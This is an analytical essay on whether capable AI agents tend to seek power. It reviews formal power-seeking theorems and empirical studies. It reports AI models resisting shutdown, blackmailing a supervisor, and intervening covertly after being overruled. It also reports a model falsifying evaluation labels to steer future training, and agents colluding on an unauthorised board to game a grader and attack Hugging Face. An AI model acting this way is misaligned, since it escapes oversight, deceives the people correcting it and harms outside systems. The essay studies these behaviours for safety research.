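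Suppose the laboratory's scheduler can either shut down at midnight or carry on. Shutdown is a state it can never leave. If it carries on, it can settle permanently into running simulations, checking old results or testing the machines. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. Carrying on leads to a state with a power of 3/4, because the scheduler can then pick the best of three options, and the highest of three such numbers averages 3/4. In the model's terms, the scheduler seeks more power by carrying on than by shutting down. The model doesn't represent permission, so this is true whether the laboratory has ordered the shutdown or only offered it.

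Carrying on is also the best choice for most ways of assigning four different rewards to the four final states. Rewards of 10, 6, 3 and 1, for example, can be assigned in 24 ways. Six of these give the 10 to shutdown and 18 give it to one of the other states. If the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run, carrying on is therefore optimal in 18 of the 24 cases, or 3 in 4. Any other four different numbers would give the same result.

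Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense. They take a reward function, list every way of rearranging its rewards among the states, and count how many rearrangements favour each option. Roughly, they prove that if the lasting outcomes of one option include a copy of the lasting outcomes of another, at least as many rearrangements favour the first option as the second. Shutdown is a single final state, so in many environments most rearrangements favour avoiding it. The general theorem guarantees only a majority or a tie, and the figure of 3 in 4 is specific to this example.

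It also depends on the agent looking ahead. With γ at 0, the scheduler compares only the reward for being off with the reward for the first moment of carrying on, so the three routines that come later make no difference. Each reward is equally likely to be the higher one, so the odds are even.

Optimal agents don't always go where they would have the most power, so the result is not a tautology. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The more powerful state gives access to every lasting outcome the other does, and more. Yet with random rewards, the action leading to the less powerful state is optimal two-thirds of the time, because going to the more powerful state is usually a detour.

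The definition also assumes that the agent knows the best policy for any goal. By that standard anybody can win the lottery, because some policy picks the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a second version, in which power depends on the policies an agent could actually find. A password that the scheduler would never guess adds to its power in the first version but not in the second.

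The theorem supports the usefulness claim and makes it precise for environments with the right structure. It would support the pursuit claim too if real agents were optimal and every rearrangement of their goals were equally likely. Turner and colleagues don't claim that these conditions hold. They note that some rearrangements may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The theorem also leaves the question of opposition open. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, and they say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower anyone else.

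### Dreamland

Thorstad thinks this theorem concerns the wrong step of the argument for catastrophe. People usually bring up resistance to shutdown to answer the objection that we could switch off a system that was trying to disempower us. That answer assumes the system is trying to disempower us, which is what the catastrophic pursuit claim has to establish.

In his most original objection, he replaces the single shutdown state in the environment with a closed region called Dreamland. An agent that enters Dreamland can never leave. It can move between any two states there in one step, but it can do only harmless things, such as counting sheep.

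Suppose Dreamland has nine states and the scheduler's other options are the same three routines as before. If each of the 12 states is equally likely to be the best, entering Dreamland is optimal in 9 cases out of 12. The chance that the scheduler stays at work therefore falls from 75 per cent to 25 per cent.

Thorstad argues that this leaves defenders of the theorem with two unattractive choices. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case developers could remove the threat by building a Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that nine ways of counting sheep are much the same, and wouldn't prefer Dreamland just because it had more states. But then the number of states is also a poor reason to expect agents to avoid shutdown.

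A running system can bring about more different futures than one that is switched off, however we label them, but this matters only if the agent cares about the differences. If the scheduler valued its three routines equally, it would have only two options to compare, shutdown and work, and if their values were assigned at random, each would be preferred half the time. We therefore can't tell how many outcomes to count without knowing which differences matter to the agent, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed not to require that knowledge.

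Dreamland would probably fail as a safety measure. A scheduler whose goal is to finish simulations has no reason to enter a place where none are finished, however many states that place has. But this prediction also depends on knowing something about the scheduler's goal, so it doesn't support the counting argument.

### Agents that do not choose perfectly

Real systems rarely find the optimal policy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. A decision procedure takes some setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. It is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever a setting makes it choose from the first set, rearranging that setting makes it choose from the second. If n rearrangements do this and never produce the same setting twice, at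 least n times as many settings lead to the second set as to the first.

In their example, the video-game character Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him, or go right and get either a cherry or an apple. Suppose death is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0. Swapping death's value with either fruit's makes that fruit the best outcome. Each set of values that leads Pac-Man to choose death therefore corresponds to two that lead him to survive. In the scheduler's case, three such swaps give a ratio of 3 to 1, matching the earlier 3 in 4.

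The condition covers a wide variety of procedures, even one that ignores its settings and picks an outcome at random. The random procedure qualifies because two of Pac-Man's three outcomes require him to survive. The only procedure in the example that fails the condition is one that always chooses death. This generality weakens what "tends to seek power" implies, because a random picker would not give up anything to keep its options open, or look for another route if somebody blocked the first.

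Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which the player collects treasure in a temple full of traps. The learning algorithm DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room, whatever rewards it is given, so it can't be retargeted to outcomes outside that room. Go-Explore, which explores better, probably can. Turner and Tadepalli infer that learning methods become more retargetable as they improve, and speculate that sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning would, for most reward settings, train agents to seek power in the real world. Customers also want agents that they can direct to almost any task, which is close to wanting retargetable ones.

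However, the answer can reverse depending on what we rearrange. The player has five possible first moves. Suppose that every move except climbing down the ladder is fatal. If we rearrange rewards among the *moves*, four out of five arrangements favour something other than climbing down, and the player dies. Most arrangements of rewards among the *outcomes* favour staying alive, so the player climbs down. Turner and Tadepalli point out this difference themselves, and consider retargeting among outcomes both more worrying and more useful in practice.

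The strength of the tendency also depends on how the reward is defined. When every possible screen in the game has its own reward, the settings that lead the player out of the first room greatly outnumber the rest, because there are far more screens outside. When the reward depends on how many keys, swords, torches and amulets the player holds, the argument for a capable explorer guarantees only that at least as many settings lead the player out as keep the player in. Developers usually reward features of this second kind, such as finished jobs or passed tests, rather than giving every state of the world its own reward, so the very large ratios in the first case are a poor guide to practical training.

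This result extends the usefulness claim to many agents that are far from optimal. It supports the pursuit claim only if we also assume that people, or the training process, choose settings without regard to where they lead. Turner and Tadepalli say their results do not prove that people will build unaligned agents that seek power over the world, and give no cause for concern about an AI that shares human interests. Turner later emphasized how a system selects its plans, which is consistent with this qualification.

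### Goals that training leaves open

Training should rule out many of the rearrangements. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) therefore counts only the goals that remain possible after training. This training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the trained agent's behaviour during training was the best available.

CoinRun, a game in which an agent earns reward for reaching a coin, shows why this set can contain unwanted goals. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's behaviour was consistent with both the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

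Krakovna and Kramar then imagine an agent in a situation it never met in training, where it can shut down or carry on. Training gives no information about the rewards of states the agent never visited, so we can swap those rewards and still have a goal that fits the training. Suppose shutting down gives a one-time reward of 10, while carrying on lets the agent keep returning to a state with a reward of 4. After discounting, all those visits together are worth twice the reward of one visit, so carrying on is worth 2 × 4 = 8 and the agent shuts down. If we swap the two rewards, shutting down is worth 4 and carrying on is worth 2 × 10 = 20, so the agent carries on.

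If there are n states the agent can return to often enough, there are n such swaps. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. The minimum is 75 per cent with three such states and 99 per cent with 99 states.

Of all these theorems, this one comes closest to the pursuit claim, because it is about trained agents. It needs several assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list and would like future work to relax:

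- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training selects that goal at random from the compatible set.
- The environment has finitely many states and actions.
- No state has a negative reward.
- The agent gives a lot of weight to the future.
- From the new situation, the agent can't reach any state that it visited in training.

The ban on negative rewards matters because an agent receives the shutdown reward only once but can collect rewards from other states repeatedly. With no negative rewards, the agent loses nothing by continuing to run, so it has a reason to continue from the start. If the scheduler were penalized for each hour it ran, for example for using electricity, stopping would be the better choice for many more goals.

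The assumption of random selection is harder to defend, and the CoinRun agent's behavior is evidence against it. A goal picked at random from the compatible set would assign arbitrary values to unfamiliar places, and the agent would head for whichever had the highest value. The real agent followed a simple rule that had worked in training, so its goal was uncertain but not random. Similarly, a scheduler that learned to stop whenever researchers told it to on weekdays would probably also stop when told to on a Sunday, even if every Sunday state was new to it. But it might instead have learned the equally simple rule of stopping only when somebody was watching.

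Non-random goals could therefore be worse than the count suggests. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes agents with misaligned goals that, like Byrnes's planners, behave well only to avoid penalties. Their good behaviour earns high reward, which reinforces the goals that led them to seek that reward. If training works like this, it favours goals that motivate power-seeking instead of choosing evenly among those that fit, but the theorem can't show whether it does.

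### How strong the bias is for random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent, Sia, would have random desires. Each way the world could turn out satisfies Sia to a random degree, independently of the others, and Sia chooses the option with the highest expected value. Gallow still finds much less instrumental convergence than Bostrom expected.

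In a single choice between two actions, with no further choices to come, Sia is equally likely to prefer either action, whatever the actions are. With three or more actions, some can be more likely to be chosen than others, but the differences may be modest. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the chances are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. If Sia can care about how an outcome comes about as well as about the outcome itself, each of n actions has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen, which is 25 per cent for three actions and 12.5 per cent for four.

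The differences arise because, under a somewhat stronger assumption about the random desires, Sia favours actions that leave less to chance. Gallow measures this by squaring the probability of each outcome, adding the squares and taking the square root. A certain outcome scores 1, and a fair coin toss scores

√(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71.

An action with many possible outcomes mixes good and bad ones, so its expected value is usually close to the average. An action with one certain outcome is more often the best available, and also more often the worst.

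This bias doesn't particularly favour the goals on Bostrom's list. Sia can't easily predict what a cleverer version of itself would choose, so self-improvement may leave more to chance. If Sia is very disruptive, staying in existence may leave more to chance than ending its existence.

Gallow does confirm one of the goals Bostrom proposed, preserving one's desires. Suppose somebody offers to change Sia so that it will later choose B over A. If Sia already prefers B, the change makes no difference. If it prefers A, it has a reason to refuse. So in simple cases like this, Sia is more likely to keep its desires than to change them.

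Sia is also biased towards actions that leave more choices for later. Gallow imagines a game that offers Sia a different prize each day and ends when Sia takes one. If there are ten prizes and Sia has to take one by the last day, nine of the ten possible plans begin by waiting. If all the plans leave equally little to chance, and Sia reliably follows the plan it picks, it will very probably wait on the first day.

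The scheduler's choice at midnight has the same form, since three of its four plans begin with carrying on. Gallow therefore disagrees with Turner and colleagues less about the count than about what it means. Having more choices later isn't the same as surviving, controlling resources or having power in the ordinary sense, though these may coincide in a particular case. Thorstad, citing Gallow's work, adds that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

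Gallow concludes that the biases "at best weakly support" the view that superintelligence is likely to cause an existential catastrophe. They do support a weak form of the pursuit claim, namely that random desires make some choices more likely than they would be by chance. But a weak bias isn't necessarily reassuring. Tarsney remarks that even a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

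### When options can be ranked by power

In Tarsney's own results, an agent faces a tree of choices and chance events and gives a value to each final outcome. The results don't assume that it collects rewards as it moves from state to state. The agent has more power in a position from which it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for those outcomes. Different precise definitions of "wider" lead to different predictions about an agent with random goals.

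| How the range from position A compares with the range from position B | What an agent with random goals does |
|---|---|
| A's range includes all of B's and more | More likely to choose A |
| A's range extends beyond B's in every direction | Almost certain to choose A |
| A's range includes all of B's and more once we relabel the outcomes | At least as likely to choose A |
| A's range extends beyond B's in every direction once we relabel the outcomes | More likely to choose A |

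Money or computing power might let an agent achieve more, whatever its goal. If so, almost any agent would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it. But real choices rarely fit the first two rows, because nearly every action rules something out. When the scheduler logs in to the second cluster, it gains machines but gives up a future in which the researchers have no reason to distrust it.

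Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking by power can predict the choices of an agent whose goals are unknown. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. A second position lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12.

An agent that thinks nine of the outcomes are perfect and one is worthless wants to be able to avoid the bad one, so it prefers the first position, which is worth 1 to it, to the second, which is worth 11/12. An agent that thinks only one outcome has any value prefers the second position, which is worth 1/4 to it, to the first, which is worth 1/9. So without knowing which sort of agent training tends to produce, we can't say which position gives more power in any sense that predicts behaviour.

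The prediction is firmer for extreme power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty is nearly as good as, or better than, any other position, whatever the agent wants. Tarsney therefore expects the theory to be most informative about superhuman agents with a good chance of getting such power. The theory may predict very little in a world of many powerful parties, where nobody can hope for that much power and trying to get it is dangerous. This agrees with Bostrom's focus on a superintelligence without serious rivals.

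Tarsney's result is the formal result most relevant to the catastrophic pursuit claim, but it doesn't establish that claim. The agent might be content to cooperate or averse to seizing power, as in Carlsmith's account. Tarsney allows for both possibilities and doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

This kind of power also doesn't have to come at anyone's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like mushrooms and green peppers, and who are so deferential that they would agree to whatever any of them suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the toppings without the others losing anything. Power becomes at least partly competitive when the parties want different things and won't give way. The theorems don't establish whether AI systems and people will be in that position.

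### What would turn the counts into predictions

Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make him rob her, so half of the possible arrangements favour a crime. Adding the options of blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500 raises that share to three quarters, but it makes him no more likely to commit a crime.

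The count is informative only if the agent could easily have ended up with the rearranged values. Thorstad doubts that a reasonably trained, intelligent system could easily have ended up preferring to disempower humans rather than be shut down. He may be right, but his own upbringing isn't evidence about how neural networks learn. Both sides need to know how often training produces each kind of goal.

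Experiments could estimate this directly. Researchers might train 200 schedulers from different random starting points, with different data and rewards, and then put them in unfamiliar situations where they could accept or avoid shutdown. If the scheduler had three lasting alternatives and Krakovna and Kramar's assumptions held, we would expect at least 150 of the 200 to avoid shutdown. If only five did, training would be selecting goals very differently from a random draw. A result of 195 would strongly support the pursuit claim as it applies to shutdown.

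It would also help to vary the number of alternatives, since the theorem's minimum rises from 75 to about 97 per cent when there are 30 of them. If the schedulers then became much more likely to avoid shutdown, the number of alternatives would reflect something about how they choose. If their behaviour hardly changed, they would probably be treating many of the alternatives as equivalent, as Thorstad expects sophisticated agents to do in Dreamland.

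Evidence for the catastrophic claim would have to show what the schedulers would sacrifice to avoid shutdown. Some that avoid shutdown when doing so takes only a keystroke might accept it if they had to deceive the researchers or harm somebody to prevent it. The results would also have to hold for systems capable enough to recognise a test. Researchers would need to study what those systems were computing when they chose, or test them in conditions they couldn't distinguish from ordinary use.

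## How the same models behave under different goals and settings

Training 200 schedulers would be expensive, so researchers more often take one trained model and change its goal, its instructions or its surroundings. If skill at planning is enough to make a system seek power, these changes should have little effect on whether it does, as long as power remains useful to it.

### The blackmail tests of 2025

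The best-known tests of this kind used models that newer ones have since replaced. In 2025, Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company and gave it access to fictional emails. Thorstad recounts that the model could infer from the emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

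Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail or similar misconduct in as many as 96 per cent of the tests, according to The Jerusalem Post, and other companies' models behaved similarly. The misconduct was most likely when the model faced replacement or when its assigned goals conflicted.

These two triggers suggest different motives. A model that resists replacement may value its own survival, or it may only expect its successor to abandon the goal it was working on. Only the first motive would still apply if the successor had the same goal. A goal conflict without a threat of replacement gives the model a reason to interfere that has nothing to do with survival. Since both triggers seem to have mattered, a wish to survive probably doesn't explain everything the models did.

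The scenario also put a secret, a deadline and a threat in the same inbox, which made blackmail an obvious next step in the story. Anthropic later traced the behaviour to online text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself (Gulf News, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*), and said it had removed the behaviour from newer models. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, more cautiously report substantial progress on the original tests. If more capable models have stopped blackmailing people, capability alone can't have produced the blackmail. But they may have learned only to avoid blackmail in scenarios like this one.

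### Shutting a model down before it has finished

Palisade Research tested AI models in a much simpler situation. Thorstad describes how Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues there had thirteen models work through a list of maths problems, running a small program to fetch each new one. Partway through, a model learned that fetching the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted it as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

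Schlatter and colleagues then added an instruction to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 2 per cent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When they specified that the instruction applied even if shutdown interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time. Its resistance fell to 2 per cent only when they told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

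Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a follow-up in a similar environment. The researchers ran about 1,000 episodes with Gemini 2.5 Pro in each of several conditions.

| Situation | Episodes in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| Shutdown interrupts the maths, with no advance instruction | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Clear instruction that allowing shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
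| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

The researchers counted anything except immediately fetching the next problem as a failure, so the 7 per cent figure doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in all the other episodes. Gemini often tried to save its results or submit its answers early. Before the advance instruction, it had also sometimes done nothing, mistaking this for the way to accept being shut down. Part of the improvement therefore came from the instruction making clear how to comply, though some of the remaining failures did include attempts to disable the shutdown.

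The condition in which Gemini had already submitted its answers is the most informative. A system that valued staying in operation for its own sake would have as much reason to resist shutdown then as before, while one that only wanted to finish the maths would have no reason left. Similarly, the laboratory's scheduler should stop seeking the second cluster once its queue is empty. Gemini complied every time, and so did o3 and o4-mini in 500 episodes each.

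A perfect record over 1,000 episodes doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. In a third of the episodes where Gemini had no advance instruction and failed to comply, its output also questioned whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

Thorstad considers this evidence weak support for fears about catastrophe because it comes from a single task that involved no serious harm, and one model out of thirteen accounted for most of the resistance. But Grok 4 stood out only when the researchers had told the models to comply. Without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often. Google DeepMind tested its clearer wording on Gemini, o3 and o4-mini, so its perfect results don't cover Grok 4, the model that resisted most.

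A reader of the Google DeepMind post rejected ambiguity as the explanation. The reader argued that the models recognized that staying on would help them finish the task, but gave higher priority to following an explicit order. A clear order would then outweigh this reasoning without removing it, and would not prevent any other harmful shortcut that nobody had thought to forbid. One of the researchers distinguished between a narrow tendency to avoid shutdown because it would stop the current task and a general tendency to preserve oneself whenever possible. He thought the narrow tendency explained all the results. The reader replied that this tendency was exactly what the theory of instrumental convergence had always predicted.

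I think the reader is right about the theory and the researcher is right about the evidence. The models acted to stay in operation because it was useful, which supports the pursuit claim on a small scale, and nothing suggests that they valued operation for its own sake. How much this difference matters for safety depends on how long the work lasts. An agent that runs a company always has unfinished work to protect, while one solving ten maths problems soon has none.

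### Agents that can starve

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed language models in a grid world based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of agents foraging for food. Each agent uses energy at every step and dies when it runs out. It can gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt gave the models these rules but no goal.

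When energy was plentiful, agents reproduced and shared. In the harshest test, two agents were side by side with 20 units of energy each and nothing to gather, and even standing still used one unit per step. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of these trials and two Gemini models in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually shared its energy instead.

Masumori and Ikegami then added one sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell to zero in the published figures, although the paper's discussion describes the opposite change. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's earlier attacks may have reflected a genuine survival instinct, since they became rare once the threat was presented as part of a game.

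This argument has some merit. People kill more readily in games than in life, so a model simply copying human players should have attacked more. But the percentages are all consistent with six trials per condition. If that was the sample size, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials and then in one of six, and a gap that large would occur about 8 per cent of the time even if the extra sentence had no effect.

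In another experiment, the agents did have a task, to fetch treasure from the north of the grid. Seven of the eight models always complied when the route was safe, but four complied only a third of the time when poison lay across it. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that the wish to survive overrode the task. However, they had warned the agents that anyone who stepped on the poison would die soon. An agent that expected to die before reaching the treasure would have no reason to set out, even if the treasure was all it cared about. A more informative test would let the agent deliver the treasure and die afterwards.

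### Turning the tendency up and down

If a single sentence can change the behaviour, developers might be able to control it through the prompt. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, tested this by giving Qwen3, a family of models whose weights are public, 76 written scenarios that give a model a reason to avoid shutdown, copy itself, escape monitoring or deceive people. Hoscilowicz added one of two short endings to each prompt. One encouraged the model to finish its objective without interruption and keep its ability to act, and the other forbade deception, resistance to shutdown and similar behaviour. GPT-5.2 judged the answers.

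| Qwen3 model | Power-seeking answers when encouraged | Power-seeking answers when forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| 4B Base | 65.9% | 23.5% |
| 4B Instruct | 71.8% | 4.2% |
| 4B Thinking | 81.7% | 9.9% |
| 30B Base | 60.0% | 25.4% |
| 30B Instruct | 81.7% | 2.8% |
| 30B Thinking | 73.2% | 4.2% |

The high figures don't show that Qwen3 is inclined to seek power, because the prompt was more or less a request to do so. A model that did whatever its user wanted would produce the same pattern. The experiment shows only that the prompt's wording can produce or suppress such answers, which were written proposals rather than actions with real tools. Some of the suppression came from refusals. When Hoscilowicz forbade the behaviour, the larger Instruct model declined to answer about a fifth of the prompts on safety grounds.

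After training to follow instructions, the larger models gave slightly fewer forbidden answers than the smaller ones, 2.8 per cent compared with 4.2 per cent. The difference is about one answer, and Hoscilowicz warns against making much of it. Still, there is no evidence here that greater capability made the models harder to steer, at least within this range.

Hoscilowicz points out that developers can use this kind of control through the prompt to suppress harmful behaviour, but attackers can also use it to bring that behaviour out. Such attacks are hardest to prevent when the weights are public. If the laboratory's scheduler leaves other people's machines alone only because its instructions tell it to, its safety depends on who can edit those instructions.

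### What newer models try to protect

Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures in the models of 2026 rather than repeating the blackmail tests. They invented workplace scenarios, had an AI auditor play out each one, and kept those that produced bad behaviour. The resulting rates show that a failure recurs, but not how common it is in ordinary use.

In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main research agent on a fictional project to remove some internal representations from another model. It objected that the procedure would destroy that model's ability to say it withdrew its consent. The project leader overruled the objection, restricted where Gemini could post, and scheduled the training run. Gemini intervened without authority in 19 of 20 trials, and in 11 of those 19 it hid what it had done. Its goal was to protect the other model from a procedure it judged wrong, and it acted after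 people had left it no permitted way to object. Several other models also intervened, but they almost always told the team.

A model can behave differently each time it runs the same scenario, so a single dramatic transcript is poor evidence of what it tends to do. In a scenario about a company founder hiding a payment to himself, GPT-5.5 helped to conceal the payment in one run. In another it refused to send a misleading notice to investors, and in a third it passed evidence to a lawyer and warned the investors without telling the founder.

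The cleanest comparison in the study changes only one sentence. Lynch and colleagues asked Claude models to label 18 records "compliant" or "non-compliant". In each record, another Claude model had refused, on ethical grounds, to do what its operator asked, so the correct label was always "non-compliant", whether or not the refusal was admirable. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label at very different rates depending on what it believed the label would do.

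| What the researchers told Claude Mythos Preview | Wrong labels |
|---|---|
| Training will discourage behaviour labelled "non-compliant" | 85.6% |
| Nothing about the consequences | 27.8% |
| Training will discourage behaviour labelled "compliant" | 16.7% |

As a judge, Mythos Preview made most of its mistakes when an honest label would have trained future models out of refusing, whereas a careless judge would make as many mistakes in every condition. It was trying to influence how developers shape later models, which is a form of power nobody had given it. Models from other companies did this much less, but the researchers had chosen records about matters Claude cares about.

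Clearer instructions helped here too. When Lynch and colleagues defined "non-compliant" more strictly, Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels fell from 85.6 to 6.7 per cent. But in about three-quarters of cases it returned no usable label, mostly because it declined to take part. With the original definition and an explicit option to decline, it gave the wrong label 4.4 per cent of the time. Its objection seems to have persisted through all these changes, which affected whether it expressed that objection by refusing or by falsifying the result.

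### The break-in at Hugging Face

Laboratory scenarios are artificial, and models often detect signs of this. The incidents of 2026 happened on real systems, but nobody set them up to isolate a cause.

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by outside researchers from Redwood Research and the AI evaluator METR, reports that about 1,200 agents set up or joined an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

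The agents wanted a passing score. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the right answers without using the required flaws. But they believed a grader would read their work and reject answers obtained this way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have submitted the answers and passed. Instead they spent days trying to deceive the grader they expected, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scoring worked.

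METR used AI systems to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, and 89 aimed to get solutions or records of earlier attempts. METR did this hastily and did not check the results in detail, but both majorities are so large that they would probably remain even if a fair number of the classifications were wrong.

Two-thirds of the 100 agents also had a broader interest in credentials or shared machines. Many had no clear idea how Hugging Face would help them and hoped to find something useful there. This is close to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. The agents had a modest goal and no evident desire for power, and they sought access because access tends to be useful. They knew their actions were out of bounds, and some wondered whether they were ethical. One went ahead, reasoning "task impossible, peers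 doing it. We should continue."

The incident gives much less support to the idea of a survival instinct. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs or ruin their chance of passing, because the results would help the others. An agent that valued its continued operation above all would have refused. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated to give it up, but agreed after deciding that its own chances were already close to zero.

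The agents also showed little sign of opposing people as such. They often reasoned about getting past automated checks, but METR found only rare and weak reasoning about escaping human attention. Nor did they show much concern for people. METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. The attack on Hugging Face did real harm, but the agents gained nothing from the harm itself. In that respect they resemble the scheduler that borrows another group's machines, though they did far more damage.

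Several features of the setting made the behaviour more likely. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs can't be exploited in the required way, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. Some agents had enough budget to run for days. OpenAI had turned off the filters that block hacking in its public products, because the test was about hacking. Once agents reached the board, they received requests from other agents that they may have treated as instructions, and one researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases.

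The group seems to have strongly influenced the agents on the board. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been there for some hours before the attack took part in it. But if OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5 per cent of them. Neither figure measures how willing the model was to attack, because agents that never found the board did not face the same choice.

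A few agents held back. One recognised the activity as malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another asked the board whether to email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would be manipulating a person. The third agent had been central to the attack, so it objected to manipulating people but not to attacking computers.

METR's conclusions depend heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading and had taken part in the incident. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. We would learn most about the cause from how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, but the investigators agreed not to examine either question.

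### Claude on real systems

Anthropic's incidents involved a different kind of mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes evaluations by an outside partner in which Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, and an internal research model attacked other outside systems.

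If the models believed the evaluators, they thought they were doing their assigned work against practice targets. This behavior is dangerous, but it is poor evidence that they wanted power the evaluators hadn't offered. The same models might have stopped if the evaluators had described the setting correctly.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search of recent internal evaluations that used the company's own isolation software. The search found no case in which a model had broken through the boundary to reach outside systems. It did find that models had used configuration errors, though without compromising anything beyond the test environment. So the models took openings that people had left by accident, as the scheduler did when it found a password in a readable file. Anthropic has since added an automated check that blocks such attempts, ends the task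 and alerts a person.

### Whether the setting caused the conduct or revealed it

On one reading of these results, the setting caused the behaviour. Developers gave models conflicting instructions, impossible tasks or false information, and the behaviour mostly stopped when they corrected the problem. On the other reading, the models were already disposed to overstep, and the setting gave them an opportunity.

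A behaviour can depend on both the setting and the model. Salt dissolves in water but not in oil, and sand dissolves in neither. Putting salt in water causes it to dissolve and also reveals a property that sand lacks. Similarly, one sentence about training made Claude Mythos Preview falsify labels, but only because the model already preferred that future models keep refusing.

If capable minds inevitably seek power, the behaviour should appear under nearly any goal and instruction. The evidence so far fits a narrower disposition. Models overstepped when a limit got in the way of an assigned task, or when they objected to what people were doing, and they usually stopped when someone made the limit clear or the task was over. This is strong evidence against inevitability, but it is much less reassuring about safety, because people will keep giving agents difficult tasks with incomplete instructions.

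The July incident is the hardest to attribute to the setting alone. The instructions made clear that only the intended flaw counted, so ambiguity can't explain the models' behaviour as it could in the maths test. OpenAI researchers also told METR that the models involved had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May, which suggests a habit that went beyond one badly designed benchmark.

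The Decoder reports that METR has called on AI companies to investigate the motives behind such incidents and how training and deployment produced them. Researchers could do this by recreating the July conditions in a simulation with no access to real systems and changing them one at a time. Suppose they ran the same model 1,000 times in each of the following situations, always with another organisation's credentials within reach.

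| Situation | If the agent only wants to pass | If the agent wants access for its own sake |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible task, no credit for reporting it | Often takes the credentials | Often takes them |
| Impossible task, full credit for reporting it | Rarely takes them | Often takes them |
| Solvable task | Rarely takes them | Often takes them |
| Task already finished and scored | Almost never takes them | Often takes them |

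Both explanations predict the same behavior in the situation closest to the July incident, so only the other situations can distinguish between them. For example, if agents still took the credentials after their work was finished and scored, it would be hard to attribute this to the impossible task.

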